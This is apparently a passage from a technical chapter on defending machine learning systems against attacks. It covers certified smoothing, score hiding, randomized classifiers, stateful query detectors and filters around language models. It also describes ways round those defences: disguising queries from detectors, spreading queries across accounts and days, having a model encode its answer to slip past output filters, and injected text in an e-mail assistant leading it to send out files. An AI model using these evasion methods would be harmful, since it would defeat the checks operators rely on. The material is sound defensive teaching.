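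| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under a stronger attack | What the stronger attack added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the strongest signals in a layer | 18.50% | 7.40% | more restarts, mainly of Square Attack |
| Adds a block based on differential equations | 71.28% | 64.20% | inputs crafted on the network it was built from |
| Removes small variations in internal signals | 75.28% | 73.10% | a smooth approximation of the removal step |

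The third defence has the highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard, and Bunzel calls it the most robust CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench ranks it second because the ranking is based on each model's accuracy under the strongest known attack.

A tester can look for signs of masking. An attacker who knows the parameters can do everything an outsider can, so if a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, its search must have been poor. The success rate should also approach 100% as the permitted change grows, because a large enough change can turn any picture into one of another class. If the rate levels off below that, the attack is probably getting stuck. Neither check can prove that a defence works, but each can show that a test was too weak. Defences for language models need adaptive tests for the same reason.

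### A guarantee for one kind of change

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, so it holds even against untested attacks within that limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain this guarantee for any classifier, including networks too large for earlier proofs.

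1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Classify all the copies.
3. Return the most common label.

If the most common class receives a share *p*A of the votes and the runner-up a share *p*B, the answer stays the same for every change with a straight-line length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. Take noise of 0.5, with 99% of the votes for the top class and 1% for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

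The guarantee works because moving the input also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote shares can't change much. Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius anyone can guarantee from the vote shares alone.

Because the spam filter's boundary is flat, smoothing doesn't change its labels. The advertisement (2, 1, 0) gets a certified radius of 0.80, exactly its distance from the boundary, so a correct certificate can still be too small to be useful.

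The certificate also covers only changes measured by straight-line length. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a length of 1.16 allows only 0.003 per value, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. A change of 8/255 to every value has a length of about 12, and a sticker that changes 1,000 values by 0.5 has a length of about 16, so the certificate covers neither. It also doesn't cover a small rotation, which people barely notice but which changes many pixel values.

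The table shows the results for ImageNet in 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee of at least the given radius.

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the picture. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to estimate the vote shares by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Getting a label without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can craft inputs that produce close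 votes, so that the system often gives no answer.

Newer versions use a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to turn noise into pictures, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. This lets the operator keep an existing classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned pictures still differ from real ones because the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately. They trained the classifier on the noise patterns that caused it the most error and report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their guarantee still applies only when the size of the attacker's change is measured as straight-line length.

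### Returning less information

An operator can round the model's scores or return only the label. This hides the small differences that a score-based attacker needs to estimate slopes. But it doesn't change the model's decisions, so the message (2, 1, 2) still gets past the spam filter even if the sender can't see its score of 3.

Rounding also does little to stop extraction if the attacker chooses the queries well. Suppose the filter converts its score minus the threshold into a probability, as in logistic regression, and rounds it to two decimals. The message (0, 0, 1) has a probability of 0.0025, which the filter returns as 0.00, so the attacker can't recover the score. But rounding loses much less information for messages near the boundary.

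| Message (a, b, c) | Score minus threshold | Probability returned | Attacker's estimate of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| (1, 1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 | −1.99 |

From these four answers, the attacker gets weights of 2.94, 0.99 and −1.99 and a threshold of 3.94. The true values are 3, 1, −2 and 4. Rounding mainly forces the attacker to find the boundary first.

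Returning only labels works better, but an attacker can still copy the model by making more queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many to copy logistic regressions. Decision-based and transfer attacks don't need scores at all. Withholding scores also takes useful information away from honest users. For example, without scores, a hospital can't have a person check every case in which a diagnostic model has low confidence.

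### Choosing among classifiers at random

An operator can train two classifiers and pick one at random for each input, so that the attacker can't know which one the operator will use. Suppose the operator picks at random between the spam filter and the earlier surrogate, which flags a message when 2a + b − 3c exceeds 3. The message (2, 1, 1) passes the surrogate but not the spam filter, so it gets through half the time. With one more colleague word it passes both, so the spammer has to add only that word to defeat the random choice.

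Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, found that the best policy for an operator choosing between two classifiers tends to be either an equal split or no randomness. If the attacker tailors one input to one classifier, the operator should choose each with probability 1/2, even if one is less accurate. Any other split would favour one classifier, and the attacker would target that one. If the attacker instead disrupts a broad range of inputs, the operator should usually use the more accurate classifier, because such attacks depend little on which classifier is in use.

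The equal split protects less than it may seem to. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs, a tailored attack succeeds with probability

1 − Δ/2.

Two classifiers that are each wrong 2% of the time can disagree on at most 4% of inputs, so the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. Less accurate classifiers can disagree more often and so give better protection, but Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using bad classifiers. The formula assumes that the two disagree on crafted inputs as often as on ordinary ones, but an input crafted to fool one classifier often fails against another. The protection could therefore be better in practice, unless the attacker crafts an input that fools both.

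Randomness also makes a classifier harder to copy. Vorobeychik and Li proved that if an operator can efficiently learn a single classifier from data, an attacker who sees enough of its answers can efficiently learn it too. If the operator instead picks at random between two classifiers, the attacker's best copy disagrees with the system on a share Δ · min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of inputs, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree and *p* is the probability of using the first. In tests on e-mail data, the benefit shrank as the classifiers got more training data, because they became more alike.

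### Limiting and watching queries

A rate limit restricts how many queries each account may send, so it only works if accounts are hard to get. The exchanges that Anthropic complained of in February 2026 averaged about 670 per account, which many ordinary customers could exceed. Smaller jobs, such as a RayS attack on one image, may fit within a single account's limit.

Operators can also look for related queries, because decision-based and score-based attacks send many slightly altered versions of one input. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) therefore proposed keeping a history of queries.

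1. Convert each incoming query into a short description, such as a list of numbers from a neural network or a set of hashes, which are compact fingerprints.
2. Compare it with the stored descriptions of earlier queries.
3. If the match is closer than a threshold, reject the query or suspend the account.
4. Store the new description.

The defence by Chen and colleagues reset itself after each detection. *Blacklight* (2020) found that this defence caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. Blacklight compares hashes of queries across all accounts and rejects queries that match. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences like Blacklight cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%.

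That result holds for attackers who don't adapt. Chen and colleagues had already described "query blinding", in which the attacker disguises related queries to get around the detector. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that newer attacks adjust the direction and size of each change so that no two queries are similar enough to trigger an alarm. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* reports evading Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), a wider evaluation, reaches the conclusion in its title. It also notes that Blacklight is designed to clear its history about once a day, so a patient attacker could spread the queries over several days.

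A lower similarity requirement catches more disguised queries but also more harmless ones, such as still pictures from a security camera, which are nearly identical for hours. If a service receives a million legitimate queries a day, a detector that wrongly rejects 0.1% of them blocks 1,000 every day. The operator can instead flag accounts that send many queries near the decision boundary. This can come too late, because an attacker whose queries are close to the boundary is probably close to success. An attacker can also divide such queries among several accounts.

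None of these detectors stops a transferred input that succeeds on the first try. Detection is still useful when the attacker has no good surrogate, because it turns an easy search into a slower one that needs more skill.

### Filters and permissions around a language model

Operators can place classifiers before or after a language model. A classifier placed after the model, called an output filter, has an advantage because it checks the text that would do the harm. A jailbreak may hide its purpose in a story or a code, but the answer usually has to be readable to be useful. Attackers can respond by asking the model to encode its answer too.

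In early 2025, Anthropic published results for filters it had trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden requests. In an automated test, the filters lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. These are Anthropic's own figures for one version of the system.

Even a filter that rarely refuses harmless requests can block more of them than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 95% of these while wrongly refusing 0.38% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 3,800 harmless ones. That error rate may be acceptable if the harmful requests concern weapons and the harmless users can rephrase, but not if a refusal locks someone out of their account.

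A filter can't stop every attack, because attackers can search for inputs that pass it, as Nasr and colleagues did with four injection detectors. An operator can also limit what the model's output can trigger, which doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. An attacker can steal files through an e-mail assistant only if the assistant reads text the attacker planted, has access to the files, and can send them out. If the software around the model only permits messages to addresses the user has approved, the assistant can't send the files to a new address, even if it follows the attacker's instructions completely. The rule must cover every way of sending data out, including web requests and links that load automatically.

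Vassilev and colleagues write that an attack's impact depends on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. This also applies to classifiers, such as the face recogniser at the Chinese tax office.

Restricting an assistant's permissions makes it less useful. If it can't write to new addresses, for example, it can't answer a new customer. An operator can have a person approve such actions instead, but people who see many harmless requests may start approving them without reading. Restricting permissions also doesn't protect the text the assistant produces. Even an agent with no tools can repeat a false claim from a web page in its summary, and the user may act on it.

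### Protecting the model and its training data

Defences against crafted inputs don't necessarily protect confidentiality, and some may weaken it.

| Defence | Crafted inputs | Copying the model | Membership tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | fewer succeed, for the kind of change used in training | no direct protection | can make members easier to recognise |
| Rounding or hiding scores | the attacker needs more queries | the attacker needs more queries | the attacker has to measure distances instead |
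| Detecting related queries | slows searches but not transfer | catches methods that alter earlier queries | slows distance measurements |
| Differential privacy | no direct protection | no protection for the parameters | limits every possible test |
| Watermark | no protection | evidence after the copying | no protection |

Adversarial training can help an attacker tell whether a picture was in the training set, because it makes the model resist attacks on its training examples better than attacks on new ones. The attacker could therefore guess that a picture was in the training set if it is hard to attack. On the CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues trained, this test would identify almost all the training pictures but also wrongly include nearly half of the others.

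Detecting related queries can hinder copying when the attacker builds each query from an earlier one, as Papernot and colleagues did to train their surrogates. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* gives this as the reason such detectors work against some extraction methods. There are far fewer related queries to detect when someone copies a classifier by sending a million unrelated public photographs.

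Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. A training procedure M has this property with parameter ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S).

The usual method limits how much each record can change the parameters in a training step and then adds random noise to the combined change. The guarantee holds whatever queries the attacker sends, and even if the attacker has the parameters. It implies that

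share of members identified ≤ e^ε × share of non-members wrongly called members.

The more dangerous test in the earlier comparison correctly identified 2% of members and wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members, a ratio of 20. Such a test is impossible if ε is below ln 20, or about 3. With ε = 1, a test with the same false alarm rate can identify at most 0.27% of members. Many practical systems use a slightly weaker definition that allows a small probability of exceeding this limit.

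The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on unusual cases, for which it has few records to learn from. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If ten records contain the same letter, the limit for that letter is ten times as large (10ε). Differential privacy also doesn't hide the model, so an attacker can recover the spam filter's weights with four queries no matter how the operator trained it.

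An operator can make copying harder by altering the answers, for example by adding noise to the probabilities while leaving the most likely label unchanged. If the noise is new each time, an attacker can repeat the query and average the answers. Averaging 100 answers reduces noise of 0.05 to about 0.005. The operator can prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same input. The noise doesn't hinder an evader who needs only the label, and a copier can still train on the labels. For language models, changing the wording or withholding the reasoning can make answers less useful for training a rival model, but paying customers get the altered answers too.

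A watermark helps an owner recognise a copy of their model. The owner can train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs and later send these inputs to a suspected copy. Suppose there are 20 secret inputs and an independent model has a 10% chance of matching each answer. The chance that it matches ten or more is about 7 in a million, so ten matches would be strong evidence of copying.

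A watermark made of unusual answers to secret inputs survives only if the copied model learns those answers too. Someone who trains a student model on ordinary questions may never send anything like the secret inputs, so the student wouldn't be trained on the unusual answers. For text, the owner can instead make the model use certain words slightly more often, a pattern that a student may pick up from ordinary answers. Rewording the answers before training weakens this pattern.
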